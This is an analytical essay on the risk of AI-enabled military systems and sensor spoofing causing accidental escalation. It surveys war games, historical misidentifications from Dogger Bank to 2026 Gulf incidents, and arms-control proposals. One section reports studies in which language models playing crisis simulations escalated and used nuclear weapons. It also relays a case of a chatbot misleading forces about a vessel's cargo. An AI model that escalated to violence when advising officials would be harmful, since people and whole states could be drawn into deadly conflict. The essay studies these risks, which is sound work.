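RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory war game in which both sides used AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment. This signaling may help explain why people are slow to forgive an AI accident. If one side had made its drones more autonomous to show resolve, the other could reasonably treat a mistaken strike as the result of that decision.

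RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals states send each other, especially signals of de-escalation. If B moved its guns back from the border to show restraint, A's software might report only that artillery was moving. A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often it would happen.

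The Hoover Institution at Stanford has included an AI accident in a war game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on the game, which 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced a large number of small Chinese maritime militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation.

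In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China then tried either to escalate the crisis or to preserve the status quo, and the teams had to plan a response.

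China's attitude affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. The experts may still have considered the weapon's quality, because a sample this small could miss a real effect. If half of the 48 teams had an accurate weapon and half an inaccurate one, and about half of all teams chose a given action, the gap between the groups would have to be about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant.

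This game is unusually close to the border case because an American machine accidentally harms people from another state. The result suggests that B's first reaction would influence A's next step, so A might be more cautious if B asked for an explanation than if B opened fire. But the game can't show which of these B would choose, because the players are in A's position and the researchers decide how China reacts.

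*AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, lists what appears to be the same series in Hoover's archive. The series ran from August 2023 to November 2024 with people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities.

In a Hoover war game in autumn 2025, political staffers and China specialists in Washington played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission. A participant describes the game in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system to coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The participant's group approved it on condition that people gave the final order to fire. A few days later, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing US soldiers. American politicians and media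 called for payback, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the US president was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

Every group kept the requirement for human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. That fits the reluctance to act on AI-analysed intelligence that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found. The requirement did not stop the machine from firing, because the script had it fire anyway. The American reaction was also scripted, so it is evidence of what the designers considered believable, but only weak evidence of what the United States would do.

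War games may make people more aggressive than they would be as real officials. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that games give players a strong bias towards action that they would not have in real life. Lin-Greenberg also warns that low stakes and short deadlines may lead players to take more risks. If they are right, the restraint of the teams that lost a drone is better evidence of how officials would respond than the airstrikes of the teams that lost a crew.

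### Language models as leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The models' choices are weak evidence of what a government would do, but how they behave in a crisis matters if officials ask them for advice. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relays a report that a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese vessel's cargo led American forces to prepare to intercept it.

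Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Teams of simulated pacifists also behaved much like teams of simulated "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated discussions had little real disagreement.

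A 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues drew attention to escalation by language models, and Kenneth Payne later found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Newer work suggests that escalation depends heavily on the instructions models receive. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, some researchers have found that suitable prompts lead models to propose less escalatory options. League and Dawson had models play out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

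League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference produced the restraint. Their result is still a useful warning about games with people, because a team told to restore deterrence after a strike on its villagers will probably behave differently from one told to find out what happened.

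### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines civilian deaths, deception by a third party and a striking state that can offer proof.

| Study | What was lost | Cause | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | American troops | Accident with a rival's weapon | Experts from the state that was hit |
| Lin-Greenberg | An American drone, or an aircraft and its crew | Deliberate shootdown | Officers from the state that was hit |
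| Lamparth and colleagues | Chinese maritime militia | Misfire of an American AI-enabled weapon | Players advising the state that fired |
| Hoover's 2025 game | American soldiers | Malfunction of a Chinese AI system | Players advising the state that fired |

Surveys of the general public address civilian deaths more closely. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied the machine's autonomy and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Blaming an operator is very different from deciding whether to shell another country. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents. It adds that they often used "terrorist" targets,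 which may have raised approval, whereas the villagers' own government would be unlikely to see them as terrorists.

In a discussion of these games in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warns that spoofed data could push leaders into a quick decision based on bad intelligence. But in the Hoover games, the AI weapons go wrong without players having to work out whether an outsider caused it.

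A survey experiment could fill much of this gap. Officials and officers from several countries would read that a neighbour's drone had killed 40 villagers on their side of the border. One group would get no explanation. The other groups would read that the neighbour blamed an operator's error, a software error, or a third state that had disguised the lorries. Half of the people given each explanation would also see supporting evidence, such as the drone's original sensor recording or, if the neighbour blamed a third state, heaters that their own investigators had found in the wreckage.

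Everyone in the seven groups would answer three questions: how likely it is that the strike was deliberate, how careless the neighbour was, and what their government should do. For the third, the options could range from accepting an apology to a protest, sanctions, shooting down a drone, or shelling the airfield.

The first two questions measure suspicion and blame separately. If proof convinced people that the strike was a mistake but they still wanted to shell the airfield, releasing sensor data would not be enough, and A might do better to offer compensation or punish those responsible. If proof reduced both suspicion and support for retaliation, armed forces would have a strong reason to keep the original recordings. Comparing the software error with the deception would show whether people blame a machine less when it was deceived than when its software failed.

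The main obstacle is finding enough participants. Suppose that proof lowers support for shelling from 50% to 35%. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or about 1,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lin-Greenberg's survey had 158 participants. The required number would double if researchers tested the same explanations both in calm times and in a crisis, when B would already suspect A.

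A survey cannot show how officials argue with one another or how the two governments influence each other, so researchers should also run a war game with a live team on each side. A's team would hold the sensor recording and have to decide whether to release it, knowing that its release would show a rival how well A's sensors work. B's team would have the debris and whatever A chose to tell it. In some games, the researchers would tell A's team that it had ordered the strike deliberately, and would let it plant heaters and lie. Those games are needed because, if every strike were an accident, a B team that believed every excuse would appear to have good judgment.

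The same design could test a proposal from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. The agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. In half of the games, A would have told B before the crisis how often decoys fooled A's drones. If those B teams retaliated less than the others after real mistakes but just as often after deliberate strikes, sharing the information would have helped B tell the two apart. Fifty games with four people on each side would need 400 officials, and Lin-Greenberg notes that national security practitioners' demanding schedules make it hard to recruit them for games on a large scale.

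## Past misidentifications between states and what contained them

No government has had to judge a strike exactly like the one in those proposed games, but several have had to decide how to respond when another state's forces fired at the wrong target. Nearly 800 people died in the seven famous cases in the table. Only one case helped to widen a war, and nobody was hurt in the mistaken contact itself.

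| Case | What the shooters got wrong | Any deceiver? | When the truth came out | How the other state responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Took British trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats | Possibly paid informants | An inquiry reported after four months | Prepared its navy for war, then agreed to the inquiry |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Took false radar and sonar contacts for torpedo boats | No | Doubts within hours, an official history in 2005 | North Vietnam was the target of American air strikes, and the war widened |
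| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Took an airliner for an American spy plane | No | Moscow admitted the shootdown after five days and released the flight recorders about nine years later | Condemnation and limited sanctions |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Took an airliner for an Iranian fighter | No | An inquiry reported within seven weeks | Protests and a court case |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Took the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency | No | A full American explanation after about six weeks | Protests and suspended talks |
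| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Took an airliner for an incoming missile | No | Iran admitted it after three days | Claims for compensation and a court case |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Hit an airliner during a drone attack | Navigation interference, purpose unproven | Russia admitted it after more than nine months | A long diplomatic dispute |

In every case except Belgrade, the people who made the mistake were on alert for an enemy, and a deceiver can wait for such a time.

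### Trawlers in the North Sea

On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Informants had told the Russians that Japanese torpedo boats were lying in wait in European waters, and that evening a Russian repair ship signalled that torpedo boats were attacking it. A few hours later, near the Dogger Bank, the battleships mistook trawlers from Hull for torpedo boats and opened fire. The Russians sank one trawler, killed two fishermen, wounded several others and hit one of their own cruisers.

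In the older cases, the informants come closest to being deceivers. The Russians paid them for warnings, which gave them a reason to invent some, and the fleet had spent days looking for boats that weren't there.

Britain prepared its fleet for action, and British cruisers followed the Russians south to Spain. France, which was Russia's ally and had just settled its colonial quarrels with Britain, urged both sides to compromise. Within a week, Britain and Russia agreed to an international commission of inquiry, a procedure created by the Hague Convention of 1899. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, met in Paris. In February 1905 they reported that there had been no torpedo boats and that most of them considered the firing unjustified, but that this did not discredit the Russian admiral's ability or humanity. Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation.

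The crisis had passed long before the admirals reported, so the agreement to hold an inquiry, rather than its findings, calmed it. The agreement gave British ministers something to show an angry public and spared Russia from having to admit fault at once. Britain also had good reason to want a way out, since a war with Russia could have drawn in France.

In the border case, an inquiry could help only if B had some reason to expect one before it shelled A's airfield.

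### A radar contact that helped to widen a war

North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, in bad weather, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, picked up radar contacts that their crews took for another attack. Sonar operators on the Maddox reported more than 20 torpedoes. They had probably heard the noise of their own propellers reflecting off the rudder as the ship turned.

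Within hours Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, cabled that many of the contacts looked doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonarmen, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Later that day he reported that he was certain the original ambush had been real. Washington had also intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm an attack. President Johnson announced air strikes on television that night. Three days later Congress passed a resolution allowing the president to use force in South-East Asia, with only two senators opposed.

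Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later reviewed the agency's intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the agency declassified in 2005. He concluded that no attack took place on 4 August. Analysts had misread the most important message and left out most of the intercepts that did not fit.

Nobody had to deceive the Americans to produce the false contact. Better information might not have stopped them, because Herrick's first warning reached Washington before the aircraft took off. Johnson's officials had drafted a congressional resolution that spring, and with an election three months away, Johnson had a reason to look firm. The false contact gave the government an occasion to act on a step it was already considering. Calling it the cause of the war would overstate its role, since thousands of American military advisers were already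 in South Vietnam.

Tonkin also differs in structure from the border case. The Americans retaliated for an attack on themselves that never happened, as B might if someone fed its radar a false missile launch. In the other six cases, the mistake harmed another state's citizens or property, and that state's government had to decide how to respond.

### What the Aegis system told the crew of the Vincennes

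The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports neither of two accounts of the crew's error. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct label from the ship's Aegis combat system, while Crootof says they trusted a wrong one.

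The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats at the time. Its radar detected the aircraft almost at once but could not show its size or type. The crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because it had come from a partly military airfield and was heading towards the ship.

The crew then tried to identify the aircraft by its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. Military and civil aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The ship's recordings show that the airliner sent only a civil Mode III code, but one operator reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, the operator had probably left the query aimed at the airport as the airliner flew away, and so received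 an answer from a military aircraft on the ground.

The crew missed other chances to catch the mistake. A crew member looked for the flight in a timetable of commercial traffic but overlooked it. An officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recordings show that it was climbing the whole time. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so he relied on what people called out. He decided to fire less than four minutes after he first considered the aircraft a threat.

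Aegis therefore had the right altitude and the right code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no correct identification to overrule. The system did not label the aircraft a fighter either. The F-14 label came from a person who misread a real signal. The inquiry put much of the blame on stress and on what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend new data to fit the attack they expect. That resembles confirmation bias more than automation bias or algorithm aversion.

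The Navy was investigating its own crew and its own expensive new system, so it had an interest in finding that the equipment had worked. But data from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, agreed with the Vincennes's recordings, and the frigate's captain had judged that the aircraft was no threat. The published inquiry left out that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it fired. The admiral who was the top US military officer at the time acknowledged the ship's position in 1992.

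The mistaken code is the detail most relevant to spoofing. A genuine military signal was accidentally attributed to the wrong aircraft, and trained people who already expected an attack believed the identification. Someone could try to cause the same mistake deliberately by transmitting such a code near an airliner.

Iran accused the United States of a deliberate crime and later sued it at the International Court of Justice, but it did not attack American forces in response. Eight years of war with Iraq had exhausted the country, and about two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a UN ceasefire. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that Washington was entering the war on Iraq's side. If so, Iran's mistaken belief that the shootdown was deliberate made it more cautious.

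Iran may have retaliated later. Investigators of the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland that December at first suspected that Iran had ordered it in revenge. A Scottish court eventually convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and Iran's involvement remains unproven.

### An embassy and three more airliners

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber destroyed much of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer had used an unsuitable method to estimate the headquarters' position from street addresses. The databases meant for checking such errors still listed the embassy at its old address, which it had left in 1996. The bombs hit where the crew aimed them. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have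 had a similar cause.

Beijing never publicly accepted this explanation. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the government suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. President Clinton apologised in public. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and China paid $2.87 million for the damage to American property. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others.

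The Soviet Union handled its mistake much worse. On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines 007 strayed over Soviet territory, probably because its crew had left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading. An American reconnaissance aircraft had flown off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet air defence assumed the airliner was another one. A fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing 269 people. Moscow first said the airliner had flown on, then admitted shooting it down but claimed it was on a spying mission. The Soviets secretly recovered the flight recorders, which would have helped to settle whether that was true.

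President Reagan called the shootdown a crime against humanity, although American intelligence analysts soon concluded that the Soviets had probably not known the plane was an airliner. But he chose fairly mild sanctions and kept arms talks going. The lies still did damage because they made an honest error look like murder during one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, Iranian air defence crews were waiting for an American counterattack. One crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching from another direction. The crew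 could not reach their commanders and fired without permission.

The radar detected a real object, but the display put it on the wrong bearing, which is close to what someone spoofing coordinates would want. A false position can therefore lead to an attack even when nobody falsified it on purpose. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but blamed Iran's leadership for the conditions that made it possible. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

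The crash of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 is the only one of the seven cases known to involve interference with navigation. On 25 December 2024, the flight was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Ukrainian drones were attacking the region. The tracking service Flightradar24 reported that jamming and spoofing had made the aircraft broadcast bad position data. An explosion outside the aircraft damaged it, and it crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

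Three days later President Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for a tragic incident in Russian airspace, without saying who had fired. Aliyev demanded that Russia admit guilt, punish those responsible and pay compensation. Relations then deteriorated badly, partly over other disputes. In October 2025 Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded a few metres from the aircraft, and he blamed a Ukrainian drone and technical failures in the air defence system.

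The interference near Grozny may have been Russia's usual defence against drones, unrelated to the airliner. It could still have made the airliner harder to recognise by corrupting the position the plane broadcast. The interference and the fatal mistake happened in the same place at the same time, but no public evidence shows that the interference led the Russians to fire.

### The Gulf war of 2026

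Armed forces in the war with Iran have repeatedly hit the wrong aircraft. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM, which runs US operations in the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident* that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" three American fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived, Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the Americans thanked Kuwait for its help. CENTCOM gave no cause and said the incident was under investigation.

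Press reports fill some of the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of the shootdowns. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes an unconfirmed video that seems to show an engagement within visual range. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one such mistake was conceivable but three were baffling. According to Janes, the defence publisher, Iranian pilots claimed that their raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting. Those pilots have an obvious interest in taking credit, and confusion from a low-level raid is not the same as a false signal.

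An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Two days later, with a full investigation still under way, the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The Pentagon now uses that phrase instead of "friendly fire". Iranian officials had already said that another US aircraft was responsible. Iran had good reason to say so quickly, since Washington might otherwise have blamed the loss on Iranian fire.

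None of these official statements mentions spoofing, but they are preliminary, and an investigation can miss deception if nobody looks for it. An earlier case suggests the causes may be ordinary. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own jets over the Red Sea. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, reports that the Navy's inquiry, published a year later, blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units.

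Attacks on merchant ships are better evidence about escalation than friendly fire, since allies have strong reasons to forgive each other. These attacks can kill citizens of countries outside the war. On 9 June an American aircraft fired into the engine room of the tanker Settebello in the Gulf of Oman, killing three Indian sailors. The Americans said that the crew had ignored instructions while carrying Iranian oil through the blockade. The ship's manager replied that nobody had ever established contact with the vessel and that it had no connection with Iran, according to Schuler (2026), in *Ship Manager Demands International Probe Into Fatal U.S. Attack on Tanker*.

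The US strike that killed three Indian sailors on a commercial tanker was deliberate, and nobody has found that it resulted from a misidentification. It still shows how a large country reacted when a more powerful state killed its citizens and the facts were in dispute. AFP's *Three Indian sailors dead after US hits commercial ship* (2026) reports that India summoned a senior American diplomat. The maritime data company Windward said the tanker had repeatedly broadcast false positions to hide cargo operations at an Iranian port, and a record like that makes a ship look guilty.

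In July, CBS News' *Iran privately told Trump advisers "they made a mistake"* (2026) reported that Tehran had privately admitted that firing on ships in the strait was a mistake, but the White House wanted a public admission. A private message can stop a government from misreading an attack, but its leaders can't show that message to voters.

In the other episode, Kuwait said that six members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had raided Bubiyan Island on 1 May, during a ceasefire. One Kuwaiti soldier was injured in the exchange of fire, and Kuwait captured four of the Iranians. Iran's foreign ministry said the men had entered Kuwaiti waters by accident after their navigation system failed, but Kuwait did not accept this. Navigation interference was common in the Gulf, so Iran's explanation was possible but also easy to invent.

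### Why most of these cases ended without a war

In these cases, what the government already wanted affected the outcome more than the number of deaths did. The loss of 290 people on Iran Air 655 led to a lawsuit, while a night of false echoes that killed nobody led to air strikes. Experts at the workshop that Kunertova describes thought that casualties and physical damage drive escalation, and they may be right about how much pressure a government feels.

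Iran and China both rejected the American explanation and still did not retaliate with force, so belief in it does not explain their restraint. B might likewise hold back even if it became 94% sure that a strike was deliberate, which the calculation of B's belief showed could easily happen. In the deterrence model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender that sure of its suspect retaliates only if it would gain more than 6% of what it would lose by hitting an innocent party. Even after a massacre, a state that expects to lose a war can gain less than that by retaliating.

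Many of the injured states were much weaker than the state that fired, or far from it. Iran could not have won a war with the United States in 1988, nor could Azerbaijan have won one with Russia in 2024. Britain in 1904 and the United States in 1983 were strong enough to fight, but each would have risked a war between great powers. States A and B share a disputed border and have artillery within range of each other, so a limited reply would be easy and take few resources. The restraint shown in past cases is therefore less reassuring for them.

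Seven cases are also very few. Apart from Tonkin, where the reported attack never happened, none of them led to a war. If the other six were a random sample, the true chance of war after such a mistake could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate six cases in a row would end peacefully about 5% of the time (0.61 to the power of 6). But they are not a random sample, because people remember the cases that caused a crisis and not the mistakes that governments settled quietly. Other mistakes may be missing because a war followed and historians listed them among its causes.

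The bombing of Kassa, a city in Hungary, may have been a misidentification that led to war. Unidentified aircraft bombed the city on 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Hungary's government blamed the Soviets and went to war with them the next day. Historians still disagree about whether the aircraft were Soviet ones that had mistaken their target or belonged to another state that wanted Hungary in the war. Hungary's leaders were already leaning towards fighting, and they didn't wait for an investigation.

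Kassa is more like a catalytic attack than anything in the table, and its cause is unknown. The seven cases therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about how states react to accidents, but very little about how they react to accidents that someone arranged. A deceiver who wanted a war would look for two governments that were ready to fight, whereas in most of the seven accidents the injured government was not.

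### Apologies, inquiries and hotlines

Past cases offer only weak evidence that apologies and compensation prevented war. The Soviet Union neither apologised for Korean Air Lines 007 nor paid the families, and no war followed. The United States expressed regret over Iran Air 655 within days but agreed on compensation only in 1996, long after the danger of a war over the shootdown had passed. It settled Iran's case for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the victims' families. Such payments matter to the bereaved and can close a legal dispute, but they usually come too late to affect the first decision about retaliation.

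There is a stronger case that early admission helps contain these incidents. Iran's three days of denial in 2020 led to protests at home, and Russia's long silence after the Azerbaijani crash turned a friendly government hostile. A state loses little by admitting that it carried out a strike when the other side can prove it anyway, and the admission makes a later technical explanation easier to believe. Even before it knew why its missile hit the convoy, State A could admit the strike and promise to preserve the drone's recordings.

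The strongest evidence from a single case is for an inquiry with outside members. Britain and Russia drew back from a confrontation once they had agreed to one. Their commission worked partly because each side had a member on it and neither controlled it. The American inquiries into the Vincennes and the Belgrade bombing were detailed and faster, but they failed to convince Iran and China, the governments that most needed convincing.

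Hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, killing 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. American carriers launched aircraft to help, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the aircraft were going to attack its ally Egypt.

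The hotline worked because someone read the message. After the Belgrade bombing, President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from Clinton for a week. A leader may refuse a call because answering would look weak or because public anger is useful. In the border case, a hotline between the two armies' regional headquarters might be more useful than one between presidents, because officers could use it during the night without anyone having to announce it. They would need a way to confirm who was speaking, since someone able to deceive a drone might also try to fake a phone call.

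### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed one another, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep out of each other's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. The two navies gave notice of dangerous exercises, exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés, and met every year to review what had gone wrong.

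Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards, though improving relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the decline. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Sailors on both sides faced the same risk of dying in a collision, and a captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was following the rules. The meetings also received little publicity, which made it easier to admit mistakes.

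The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has no rule on misidentifying a target or on false signals. It would not have saved either of the airliners shot down in the 1980s. One was flying over Soviet territory, and the other was an Iranian airliner shot down by the United States, which had no such agreement with Iran. It also would not cover a phantom warship on a tracking website, because its rules govern how real ships and aircraft behave near one another.

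A less famous treaty, the 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities between the United States and the Soviet Union, is closer to the problem. In peacetime, it required each side's forces to avoid interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could harm personnel or damage equipment. It defined interference as hampering, interrupting or limiting the systems that carry signals and information, which describes jamming well. A believable false signal might not interrupt anything, so whether it would count is open to interpretation, and heaters under a tarpaulin would almost certainly not count. The agreement also protected the other side's armed forces, whereas the villagers in the border case are civilians. Still, it shows that two hostile states could agree to limit electronic interference because of the accidents it might cause.

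### What the proposals for AI would change

Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement could copy the regular meetings and quiet exchanges of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement more easily than its rules. Those rules cover actions that a captain can see, such as another ship turning its guns, but an outside observer cannot see whether a drone's software has been retrained or what its confidence threshold is for reporting a target.

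*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats this as a general obstacle to limits on military AI. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements, such as the neutron readings used to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable test reveals what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies develop much of the technology, which may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest that formal arms control may be premature, and that confidence-building measures based on openness and cooperation may be more suitable for now.

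An incidents agreement belongs mostly to that second category, so the lack of a test for software weakens it less than it would weaken a ban. B needs to know only what the drone recorded on one particular night, not everything A's software can do. A useful agreement could require A to keep the original images and the version of the model, let specialists from both sides examine them quickly, and set a period in which B would ask for an explanation before firing. If A were guilty, it could still forge its records. The agreement also would not bind a third state that had rigged the lorries, unless that state had signed it too.

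The proposed agreement would give states a forum for sharing information, where they could discuss spoofing, but it does not ban spoofing. A ban would need separate wording, and armies that rely on decoys to protect their tanks would be unlikely to accept a broad one.

The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to test the safety and security of these systems throughout their use, and to build in ways of switching off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

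The declaration doesn't mention spoofing, but it covers the problem by implication for the state that owns the drone, since a state that took the promise of security testing seriously would have to try deceiving its own sensors. It places no obligations on whoever does the deceiving and sets up no procedure for two states to use after a mistake. China and Russia did not endorse it, which leaves out some of the rivalries in which a false target would be most dangerous.

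The UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The latest group of government experts had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding its legal form. It met formally for 30 days from 2024 to 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft elements as reflecting areas on which states had begun to agree.

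World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that in September 2026 the experts agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners objected that the text did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly, and said that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it.

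A review conference in November had to decide by consensus whether to start negotiating a treaty, and its decision fell short of what most governments at the talks wanted. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

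In 2019 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, governments that develop or acquire these weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing". The principle is not binding, and it treats spoofing as a security problem for the weapon's owner. It would encourage a state to protect its drone's data links, but it does not forbid anyone to deceive the drone.

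A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the border case or Maven, because a person approves the strike in both. Even a broader treaty would need a rule for the deceiver. That rule could be a narrow ban on making civilians or civilian vehicles look like military targets, which would leave armies free to hide their tanks and build dummy launchers. It could be used against the person who put heaters under the villagers' tarpaulins if investigators could identify that person.
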